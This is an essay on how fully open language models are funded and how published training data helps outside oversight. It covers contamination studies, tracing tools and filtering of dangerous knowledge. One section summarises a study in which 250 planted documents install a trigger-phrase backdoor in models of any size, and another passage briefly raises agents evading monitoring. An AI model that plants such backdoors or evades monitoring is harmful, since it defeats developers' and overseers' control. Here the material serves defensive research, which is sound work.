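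Ai2 has kept publishing. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, came back to lead it, and on 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of fully open releases. One of them, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, is a research agent with public data and code and 4 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for Olmo 3.1. The smaller size is only weak evidence that Ai2 is retreating from large models, because researchers usually test new ideas on small ones and Ai2's new computing cluster only came into use in May.

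The clearer change is that new funders want applied work. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers $159,650 for a researcher to apply Olmo to data on Alzheimer's disease. Another, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, is for a job in a "reinvigorated partnerships function". Ai2 will probably release the results of the applied work openly, but the work doesn't require a frontier model.

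### American public money

The largest public award for fully open language models is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for researchers. Slightly more than half of the money, $77 million, comes from Nvidia rather than the government.

The NSF's money comes from a programme for mid-sized research infrastructure, so its terms treat the models as shared scientific equipment. Ai2's *NSF Mid-Scale RI-2* names partners at universities in Hawai'i, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Washington, and Nvidia says the project has pledged to give researchers the models at low or zero cost. Published data is worth paying for for this purpose because some research depends on it. Yuan He, a former Oxford researcher whom Ai2 quotes, needed access to pretraining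 text to study how often a fact appears in it and how that affects what a model knows.

The award has already paid for some useful research. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from March 2026, combines two kinds of network layer and in some cases matched earlier models with about half the training data. Other developers can use that result even if they don't use the model. Ai2 also says its researchers are asking scientists what they need from the next generation of models.

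But $152 million is a tiny budget for competing at the frontier. It comes to about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent all of that on computing at $2 a chip-hour, it would get 15 million chip-hours, less than twice what it used to develop Olmo 3. The award is also fixed, while the cost of frontier training runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, a frontier run would cost 150 times as much in the fifth year of the award as in the first.

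The U.S. Department of Energy is paying for models with open weights, but it hasn't promised to publish their training data. In 2026 it started the Genesis Open Models Initiative, and it is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee. The department asks for "transparent provenance" and invites universities, companies and national laboratories to contribute scientific text, expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning environments. Each contributor can state how others may handle its material.

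The department has a good reason for this rule, because many owners of valuable scientific data would let a government laboratory train on it but wouldn't put it online. Their data could include the expert demonstrations that fully open developers lack. The resulting model may be better for science than one trained only on public data, though outsiders will be less able to check it. The Energy Department mainly wants researchers to use its model, whereas the NSF chose full openness because it wanted them to study the models.

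### Switzerland, the European Union and Abu Dhabi

Switzerland pays for Apertus for a different reason, described on the project's website as "sovereign AI": a country should be able to run, inspect and change the AI it depends on without asking a foreign company. A government could get much of that by downloading a Chinese or American model, which would also perform better. But full openness also makes it possible to show that the model respects opt-outs and European law, which matters to banks and public offices. Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company, is the project's strategic partner and sells services based on the model.

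Most of the Swiss support is computing time. The federal institutes of technology and their sister research bodies committed more than 20 million Swiss francs in cash. The whole programme, which includes Apertus, has also had access to about 20 million chip-hours a year on the national supercomputer, Alps, worth about $40 million at $2 an hour. Because the state already owned Alps, nobody had to approve spending that much on a language model. This is probably the easiest way for a small country to pay for a model, but it limits the project to the machine the country has.

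The European Union's project, OpenEuroLLM, began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million over three years, not counting computing time on European supercomputers. About €20 million of the budget comes from the EU. The project aims to cover all the official EU languages. An early release was a set of single-language reference models with about 2 billion parameters each.

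OpenEuroLLM may not be fully open. When it started, its coordinator Jan Hajič explained that European copyright rules let the project train on some text that it can't pass on, and that it could keep that text for later inspection. A funder that wants good models in Estonian and Maltese has a strong reason to allow training on such text, because small languages have little openly licensed text.

The K2 models come from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. The university needs to attract researchers and build a reputation, and publishing everything is a relatively cheap way to get noticed when most strong laboratories publish little. By the same cost formula as before, the final pretraining run for K2-Horizon's 375B flagship cost about $5 million. If final runs took 18% of the computing, as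 they did for Olmo 3, the project's computing cost about $30 million in total. That is a rough guess, but the sum is small for a government with large oil revenues.

Abu Dhabi also funds models that aren't fully open. In 2023 another of its state institutes released the weights of its Falcon model and about 600 billion tokens of web data, roughly an eighth of the corpus it had collected. The emirate's investment fund MGX has put money into OpenAI and xAI. K2 is one of several AI investments, so the government could drop it or any of the others without changing its overall strategy.

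### Why Nvidia publishes data as well as weights

Nvidia is by far the largest funder of models with mostly open data. More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron, according to Interconnects. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are paid $350,000 a year. At that rate, pay alone for Nemotron's staff would come to $175 million a year, more than OMAI's total funding.

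Bryan Catanzaro, one of the vice presidents in charge, says in the Interconnects interview that the more important of Nemotron's two purposes is to help Nvidia learn what chips to build. A new chip has to suit the models that customers will train years later, including their number formats and how they split work between experts. Customers know a lot about this, but their findings were expensive and they keep them secret, so Nvidia trains large models itself. Kari Briski, another Nvidia vice president, told WIRED that building the models also tests the storage and networking in the company's data centres, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* (2026).

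Nvidia also uses Nemotron to get more people to build AI, because it sells to almost all of them. For that purpose, the data can matter more than the weights. Chinese companies already give away better weights than Nemotron's, so one more free model adds little to the demand for chips. Good pretraining data is much scarcer. Lambert says in the interview that for a long time only two or three public datasets were serious contenders for the best. Someone who downloads a dataset is also about to train a model, which takes a lot of chips.

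Nvidia also gains from having many customers. If a handful of companies built all the important models, they could push down prices or design their own chips. Lambert and *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* both cite customer concentration as a reason for Nvidia to support open models. Nvidia made much the same point more mildly in its annual report for fiscal 2026, writing that it sped up its open model releases "in support of market development".

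Competitors such as AMD also benefit, because Nvidia can't stop anyone from using its datasets on other chips. Nvidia can afford this because its market share is so large that it probably gets most of the extra sales.

The chip shortage is a stronger objection to the idea that open models pay for themselves. Lambert points out that even the companies that host open-weight models struggle to get enough chips. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, free models don't bring it extra sales this year. They can only help later, by keeping a wide range of customers in business until supply catches up. Nvidia is therefore paying now for a benefit that may be years away, so the spending depends heavily on the patience of whoever runs the company.

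The Decoder reported in 2026, citing a financial filing and interviews that Nvidia executives gave WIRED, that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open models. That is $5.2 billion a year, about 170 times OMAI's annual budget. *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we've got this' as company looks to future* (Revell, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so a year of this spending equals only about four days of Nvidia's sales. The Decoder calls the models "open-weight" in one sentence and "open-source" in another, so its report is no evidence that Nvidia committed the money to publishing training data.

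### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, had resigned. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is running the company while the board looks for a successor. Huang said he would be "honored" to return (Hinchliffe 2026, *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*), but the board has ruled that out.

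Huang had personally championed open models. In July he argued publicly that the US should back open-source AI, which *Jensen Huang's open-source push signals a fight* (Liang, 2026) calls a rare public intervention. Lambert describes the spending as one of Huang's "founder-style bets" and thinks it will "very likely dry up", although Nvidia's financial interest in open models hasn't changed. Lambert also thinks Huang used his influence to protect open models from regulation, and worries that politicians might now pass laws in a hurry.

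Lambert is well informed but not neutral. He worked at Ai2, which Nvidia funds, and he campaigns for more spending on open models. The other early evidence is thin. Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention open models. BNN Bloomberg's *'Business as usual'* (2026) reports that Kress promised on her first earnings call to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", but she could just as easily have meant Nvidia's large investments in its customers as Nemotron.

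Some parts of Nvidia's spending on open models are safer than others. OMAI is probably the safest, since the cluster is already running. Training large models to learn what chips to build also looks safe, because Catanzaro calls it essential to the company's survival, but Nvidia could do that without publishing anything. The datasets look most vulnerable because they carry legal risk, their benefits are distant, and the company only became comfortable releasing them in 2025. A cautious new chief executive could keep all 500 staff, continue to release weights, and quietly stop publishing pretraining data. The data released with the next generation of Nemotron will show whether that has happened.

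Meta is a precedent for a company backing open models and then stopping. Mark Zuckerberg personally argued for open models, and Meta's Llama models were the standard choice for researchers in 2023 and 2024. Lambert says in the Interconnects interview that Zuckerberg then changed his mind. Meta had never published Llama's training data, so nobody outside the company could continue the series from the same starting point. The data Nvidia has already released will remain useful even if Nvidia stops funding open models.

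### AMD, Google and other donors

AMD uses its Instella models to advertise its chips. Nvidia dominates AI training, and many developers doubt that a rival's hardware and software will work without trouble. AMD trained the models on its own chips and published every step, so developers can check. A closed model would be less convincing, and the models don't need to be at the frontier to show that the chips work.

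Instella-MoE was cheap to pretrain. By the usual approximation, pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $270,000 at $2 a chip-hour.

Google does something similar for Marin, the fully open project that began at Stanford. It lends researchers time on its AI chips, called TPUs, which Marin used to train its models. In return, Google gets researchers who know how to use TPUs. It still keeps the training data for its own Gemma models private. Each of the three chip makers has thus helped pay for a fully open model that runs on its own hardware, and none of them needed it to be the best in the world.

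Hugging Face, which published FineWeb and the SmolLM models, profits when people upload and download models, so it gains from almost any open release. It also supports other developers in kind. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's free storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting its usual download speed limits. This removes a cost that developers of closed models don't have, since publishing a fully open model means storing the training text and hundreds of checkpoints for years after training ends.

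Two older projects show how quickly donated computing can disappear. The French state gave BigScience, the collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that built BLOOM, about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. The project was planned to last a year, and its members didn't build a successor of the same size after it ended in 2022. EleutherAI trained Pythia on chips from Stability AI, a startup known for its image generators. By 2024 Stability was in financial trouble and its founder had resigned. EleutherAI survived but has since worked mainly on datasets and research with smaller models.

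#### Volunteer training

Networks of volunteers with data-centre chips can contribute more to pretraining than they could a few years ago. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on three continents. Ordinary training software combines the results from all the chips after every step, which is too slow to be practical over the internet. Prime Intellect instead let each site train its own copy of the model for about a hundred steps, then averaged the changes from all the sites and sent the result back. It also compressed the numbers before sending them, and together the two methods cut the traffic by a factor of up to 400.

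INTELLECT-1 was fully open and trained on a trillion tokens of public text. About 30 organizations and individuals supplied machines with eight H100 chips each, but at most 14 machines ran at once. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of what Apertus 1.5 70B needed. It was limited mainly by how many chips people were willing to donate, and less by the method.

Prime Intellect later switched to applying reinforcement learning to open-weight models from Alibaba and Zhipu, which produced INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3. These were much stronger models for the same effort, but they aren't fully open because the pretraining data of the original models is secret. Any small sponsor that cares about performance has the same incentive to build on existing open-weight models.

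### Who paid for data and who paid for weights

The table leaves out funders of small models and lists only sums that are public or reported.

| Funder | Project | Known support | Published training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen's estate, then his foundation | Ai2's general budget | Not public | All |
| NSF and Nvidia | OMAI, at Ai2 | $152 million over five years | All |
| Swiss public institutions | Apertus | More than 20 million francs, plus computing time | All, mostly as a list of versions to download |
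| EU and the participants | OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million over three years | What copyright allows |
| Abu Dhabi | K2 | Not public | All pretraining data; programs that generate the rest |
| AMD | Instella | Not public | All |
| Google, through free chips | Marin | Not public | All |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Reported $26 billion over five years | A large part |
| US Energy Department | Genesis-Science-1 | Not public | Not promised |
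| Meta | Llama | Not public | None |

The funders who paid for fully open models mostly wanted something other than a strong model. The NSF wanted research, Switzerland wanted control over its own AI and a clean legal record, and AMD wanted a demonstration. Publishing the training data directly served all of these aims, so they had no reason to limit it. Funders who wanted people to use the model, such as Meta and the Energy Department, generally settled for releasing only the weights. Nvidia falls in between because some of its customers run models and others train them.

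If this pattern holds, fully open models are less likely to compete at the frontier, since few funders have a strong reason both to publish the data and to pay for the best performance. Nvidia is the main exception, because it needs experience with very large training runs.

But the pattern rests on about ten cases, and it's easy to describe motives afterwards in a way that fits. The cases aren't independent, since Nvidia appears twice and several projects share data. The table also omits projects that looked for money and never found it, so it can't show how often funders refuse.

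The lack of a success so far is also weak evidence that fully open models can't compete at the frontier. If nine funders had each paid for a fully open model meant to match the frontier, and each had an independent 28% chance of succeeding, all nine would still fail about one time in twenty. Most of the actual funders weren't trying to match the frontier, so the record is even less informative than that. No one has yet spent billions of dollars on a model with completely public data. The cases do show that fully open developers don't depend on charity alone, and that many have lost support, or may soon lose it, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models.

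### Proposals for larger funding

The best-known American proposal is the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which Lambert launched in August 2025 and which grew out of Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*. Its main argument is about national competition. At the time, at least five Chinese laboratories were releasing open models as good as or better than the best American ones. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* argues that researchers build on whatever strong models they can get, so American research would increasingly depend on Chinese ones.

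The project calls for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading chips, and preferably several. It argues for concentrating the money because a cluster split among dozens of universities can't train a large model. For the same reason, it describes the government's existing programme for sharing computing among researchers as useful but insufficient. It asks companies, charities and government agencies to pay but doesn't say how much each should give. Lambert described the project as a community movement and said he wasn't raising money himself.

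ATOM calls for an ecosystem of fully open models, but says only that "the best outcome" is for developers to publish training data along with the weights. A sponsor could therefore meet its central request with an open-weight model without published training data.

Slashdot cites Lambert's estimate that 10,000 state-of-the-art chips would cost at least $100 million. Renting that many H100s for a year at $2 an hour would cost $175 million. At 25% utilization, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. If 18% of those went into the final run, as at Ai2, that run would use 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about twice what Nvidia used to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra and more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. But it is only about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-5, which came out in the same week as the proposal, and a fortieth of the lower estimate for a frontier run in December 2026.

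A single ATOM cluster would give a fully open developer enough computing to compete with the open-weight models of early 2026, if its staff were as good as those models' developers, but not enough to match the best closed models. Lambert seems to have set a higher goal since. He wrote after Huang resigned that the only lasting solution was a truly frontier open-model developer in the US, and that his best current candidate was Thinking Machines, a startup that releases open weights.

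Others have proposed an international public laboratory, usually modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. In 2023 LAION, the German nonprofit behind the image dataset, petitioned for a publicly funded facility with about 100,000 AI chips that would build open models. Renting that many chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year at the same price. CERN spends somewhat less than that each year, so a group of rich countries could conceivably afford it. The European Commission has since announced €20 billion for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but that plan is mainly meant to provide computing capacity, and companies that use the sites could keep their models and data private.

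The next table compares these sums with Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about $108 million a day. It values donated chip time at $2 an hour.

| Source of money | Approximate value per year | Days of Anthropic's computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEuroLLM, without computing time | $14 million | 0.1 |
| OMAI | $30 million | 0.3 |
| Swiss computing time | $40 million | 0.4 |
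| One ATOM cluster (proposed) | $175 million | 1.6 |
| International laboratory with 100,000 chips (proposed) | $1.75 billion | 16 |
| Nvidia's open models (reported) | $5.2 billion | 48 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the public projects because Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers. But even if only half of its computing went into research, OMAI's yearly budget would pay for little more than half a day of that research computing.

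An international laboratory funded like CERN would have a steadier income than any current project. CERN's members pay each year in proportion to their national income, so it doesn't have to find a new sponsor for every machine. A fully open developer with that kind of income could plan several generations of models and keep its experienced staff. But the members would be paying for something that every other country could download free, and some governments might refuse to publish a model that was good at hacking. CERN's budget also changes slowly, because its members have to agree on it. If the cost of frontier training kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a laboratory that started with $1.75 billion would need about $6 billion the next year to keep its place.

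## What open training data adds to oversight

Every fully open project so far has had a far smaller budget than frontier projects, and closing that gap would probably take billions of dollars a year. One argument for spending the money is that society needs people outside AI companies who can work out how a company made its model, test its claims and spot problems. Open-weight models already let outsiders do some of this. Several recent studies give a fairly concrete idea of what published training data adds.

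### Tracing a model's words

OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, shows which parts of an Ai2 model's answer appear word for word in the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, which trained on 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, the search takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) explain in *OLMoTrace* that the search is fast because it uses an index built in advance, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the list. One lookup is enough because the longest match is in the entry just before or just after that point. The software then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each.

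In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a combinatorics competition problem, and the tool found a step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching passage didn't necessarily cause the answer. The search also finds only exact matches. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, the search usually missed the true source of snippets longer than about 15 tokens, because every new name breaks the match.

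In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt this software and measured how often models repeat training text when nobody is trying to make them. They tested Olmo 3 32B, the openly licensed Comma 7B, and a Danish model built by continuing Comma's training. For each kind of prompt, they collected 10,000 outputs and searched the full training data for text from each output. The ranges in the table cover the different models and datasets.

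| Prompt | Outputs that repeat at least 50 tokens in a row |
| --- | --- |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for Olmo 3, and most of what it repeated was coding exercises and other code. The low rates for ordinary sentences are reassuring, but all three models are base models, and post-training could raise or lower these rates.

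Researchers can do some of this with weights alone. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered long passages of popular novels from Meta's Llama 3 models by prompting them with text from each book. This works if the researcher already suspects a particular book. When Barmina and colleagues prompted with the start of a training document, only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs continued that document. Most of the long matches were to other documents, so a test that checked only the expected continuation would have missed them.

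Weights alone can also mislead auditors about what a model was trained on. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after changing 1.8% of its training tokens. It completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. It presumably pieced them together from similar text. So when a model recites a passage, that is good evidence that it was trained on something similar, but not proof that it was trained on that exact text. Searching the training data can show whether it was.

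A university can afford to search the data. Indexing Olmo 3's pretraining text took Barmina and colleagues 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, which would probably cost a few thousand dollars at cloud prices, though the index fills 52 terabytes.

### Test questions in the training data

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large public corpora for up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. It cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the corpus. In DCLM-Baseline, it found 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. Across all the benchmarks, the correct answer appeared with the question in 83% of contaminated cases. It found none of GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

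A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus scored 64% on MMLU, but that score therefore probably overstates its ability somewhat. Bordt and Pawelczyk's retrained model gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Inserting benchmark answers four times raised its scores on those questions by about one percentage point, and inserting them 144 times raised the scores by 19 points. A few stray copies seem to raise scores only slightly, at least in a small model.

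Paraphrased test questions are harder to find than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds because the exercises include flattening a nested list, a task that any large collection of code will contain.

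Outside researchers found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark that Ai2 reports scores on, verbatim in Ai2's reinforcement learning data. This was a serious mistake by a careful team, and outsiders caught it because they could read the data. Ai2 has since fixed it. Closed developers probably make similar mistakes that nobody outside finds.

Standard filters wouldn't have solved the paraphrase problem. The best published method removed 6.5% of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had confirmed. K2-Horizon's developers used a modified version of Ai2's filtering tool to remove matches with 18 benchmarks from their data, but *K2-Horizon* reports that the scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

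Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were paraphrased questions from a reasoning test called MuSR, roughly the rate of duplicates they estimated for Olmo's own data. Scores for Olmo 3 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions whose paraphrases the models had never seen. In the researchers' other runs, scores on related tests mostly didn't change, suggesting the models had learned the benchmark's style more than a general skill, although one of those tests was so hard that Olmo was nearly guessing. The Qwen runs show that this experiment requires only a model's weights. But without the training data, nobody would have known a realistic rate to use or found the ZebraLogic error.

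### Learning from buggy code

A code model that has read a bug during training might be more likely to write it. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16,899 one-line bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its later fix. The researchers checked which versions appeared in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that the models in the study had trained on. The collection contained neither version in 67% of cases, both in 13%, only the fix in 14% and only the bug in 7%.

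They then gave the models the code leading up to each faulty line. The models wrote the buggy version more often than the fix in every group, and most often where only the bug had been in the training data. The probabilities they assigned to the two versions gave a less clear result, because the effect of exposure depended heavily on the measure. When the probabilities were averaged over the tokens in the line, StarCoder2 7B favoured the fix in 60% of pairs if the training data contained only the fix, and in 38% if it contained only the bug. When each line was judged by its least likely token, the figures were 68% and 78%.

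The study is also not a controlled experiment. Bugs that appeared in the training data without their fixes had survived an average of 14,152 code changes before anyone fixed them, compared with 4,735 for bugs where neither version appeared. The longer-lived bugs may simply look more natural, so that both people and models tend to write and overlook them.

With only the weights, the team could have measured which version each model preferred, but couldn't have sorted the pairs by what was in its training data. Few strong models make that sorting possible. Of the 50 best models on a popular coding leaderboard in October 2025, only two had open training data, both versions of StarCoder2.

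### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Anyone who downloads a model can remove safeguards that its developer added in post-training, usually with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could also help someone make a weapon. To filter the data for the main stage of training, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, 8.4% of the total. For the last stage of training one version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

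The filtered models did no better than chance on one kind of question about this biology, and their general abilities didn't measurably decline. They also resisted attack when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and no defence the team tried held up against further training combined with information in the prompt.

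Outsiders with only the weights of a filtered model could attack it in the same way. But they couldn't train a matching model on the unfiltered data, so they couldn't tell how much effect the filter had.

Outsiders can only partly check Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Anyone can download the model and check the 81%, but they can't see what Moonshot removed, or check the 90.5% without the unfiltered model. An attack like O'Brien's could provide indirect evidence, because if a little training restores a skill, the filtering probably didn't remove it.

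Even with the data, they might struggle to judge the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones, with offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. Kimi scored 81% after filtering, which suggests that it learned most of its hacking from ordinary code and security material.

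### Poisoned documents

Developers collect training text from the open web, where anyone can plant malicious text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much an attacker would need to plant. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

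Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether either backdoor survives post-training, so they haven't shown that an attacker could damage a finished product this way.

The researchers tested the German backdoor on Pythia, EleutherAI's fully open model family. Because EleutherAI had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and other training state, they could restart a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and change the data it trained on next. With only the final weights, they could still have poisoned the fine-tuning stage, as they did with Llama 3.1 8B, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage. The main experiment required only text and a lot of chips, not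 a fully open model. Anthropic, whose staff helped run it, has plenty of both, but most universities don't have the chips.

Open data helps less with finding real poisoned documents. If someone had planted 250 of them in OLMo 2's training data, they would make up about one in every 13 million documents, and a searcher would need some idea of what to look for. Once someone notices strange behaviour, though, an index like OLMoTrace's could find in seconds the documents that contain the trigger.

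### How open a model must be for research

Researchers argued in 2026 about how much of this openness science really needs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, object to closed models on three grounds:

- The company can change or retire a closed model at any time. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.
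- Outsiders can't separate the model from the hidden instructions, filters and search tools around it.
- The company reveals only the text of the answer, and many tests need the probabilities behind it or the model's internal states.

Open weights solve all three problems for researchers who want to measure or compare what models do. Michaelov and colleagues think training data is sometimes necessary too, mainly for explaining why a model behaves as it does. They accept closed models for showing that something is possible, for producing results that others can check, such as mathematical proofs, and for studying the products people use.

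In sociology, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) similarly advises researchers to start with small, open models and to check them on the task at hand instead of trusting benchmark scores, because others have to be able to replicate the result.

Michaelov and colleagues answer the objection that the best models are closed by arguing that researchers shouldn't choose a closed model for its reported performance, since nobody can reliably compare it with others. That is a good answer for a linguist studying language models in general, but not for someone who wants to know whether a product with hundreds of millions of users is safe, because they have to study that product.

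Their framework also seems to overrate open weights. It rates weights as sufficient for evaluating a model, but they acknowledge later in the paper that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort the results. The ZebraLogic discovery makes it hard to treat such overlap as rare. A researcher who writes a new private test can mostly do without the training data, but one who relies on public benchmarks probably needs it.

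### Do the findings hold at the frontier?

Training the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study took about 2 × 10²² operations by the usual approximation, less than a three-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Studies on fully open models are useful for overseeing frontier systems only if their findings also hold at that much larger scale.

Some findings probably transfer to larger, closed models. The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed the same while model size grew more than twentyfold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from training text and found that the filter worked better as training compute grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered one on medical text. The contamination results should also transfer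 because closed developers crawl the same web. Test questions that leaked into Common Crawl are probably in their data unless they found and removed them.

Other findings change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that the advantage of filtering web text for quality shrinks as compute grows, until a model trained on raw Common Crawl overtakes one trained on filtered text. For the filters it tested, that could take up to about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 200 to 1,700 times the estimates for a frontier run in December 2026. Developers would reach that level in three to five years if frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year. The result doesn't undermine today's practice of filtering, but it shows that a small experiment can give the wrong answer for a much larger model.

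The evidence on filtering dangerous knowledge is mixed too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a 2025 study that found one filter ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It adds that developers often don't say how much they filtered, which makes comparison difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering promising but more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly doubt that filtering keeps a model from being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, since neither takes specialized knowledge.

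The biggest problem is that small fully open models can't do some of the things people most want to oversee. Frontier models work for hours as agents, with access to files, browsers and other people's systems. Olmo 3.1 scored 0% on command-line tasks, so nobody can use it to learn how such an agent might evade monitoring. K2-Horizon is a much better subject, and its release may matter more for oversight than its rank on any index.

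Findings about how data gets into a model and what traces it leaves seem to transfer fairly well from open models to frontier ones. This is much less likely for findings about how a model behaves when it is capable enough to plan, so researchers need models close to the frontier to study that behavior.

### What a longer lag would cost

Most of the studies above would still be possible if fully open models fell further behind. They are also cheap, and their costs do not rise as frontier models advance. By the same cost formula as before, Bordt and Pawelczyk's main model cost about $4,000 to train, and each of the models in *Deep Ignorance* about $50,000. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight chips.

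Methods developed on an old, weak model can also be useful for stronger ones. Any company with its own training data could run OLMoTrace on it, and other developers already use Ai2's filtering tool.

A longer lag would mostly hurt in two other ways. First, the findings would go out of date. If a new kind of behaviour appears in closed models in January, outsiders can study it in an open-weight model four to nine months later, on current lags, but they can't trace it to its causes in the data until a fully open model shows it too. If fully open models lagged by two years, companies would have replaced the original closed model several times before anyone outside could explain the behaviour.

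Fewer people outside the companies would also know how frontier training works. The group that can do this work is already small. Xander Davies, Yarin Gal and Robert Kirk all helped write both the poisoning study and *Deep Ignorance*, and all three had posts at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Fully open projects are among the few places outside the companies where someone can learn how a large training run works and read its data, code and logs. Ai2 lost the core of its Olmo team to Microsoft in 2026. If the remaining projects train only models that are two generations old, their alumni will be less able to judge what a company tells them.

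This evidence is anecdotal, and one could reasonably object that most independent AI researchers already use open-weight models, which trail the frontier by much less than fully open models do. Those researchers would hardly notice if fully open models disappeared from the rankings. The loss would fall on the minority who study training itself, but the public depends heavily on that minority to check a company's claims about its data.

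### Letting evaluators inside

Companies can also show outsiders the real system in confidence. Anthropic's October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

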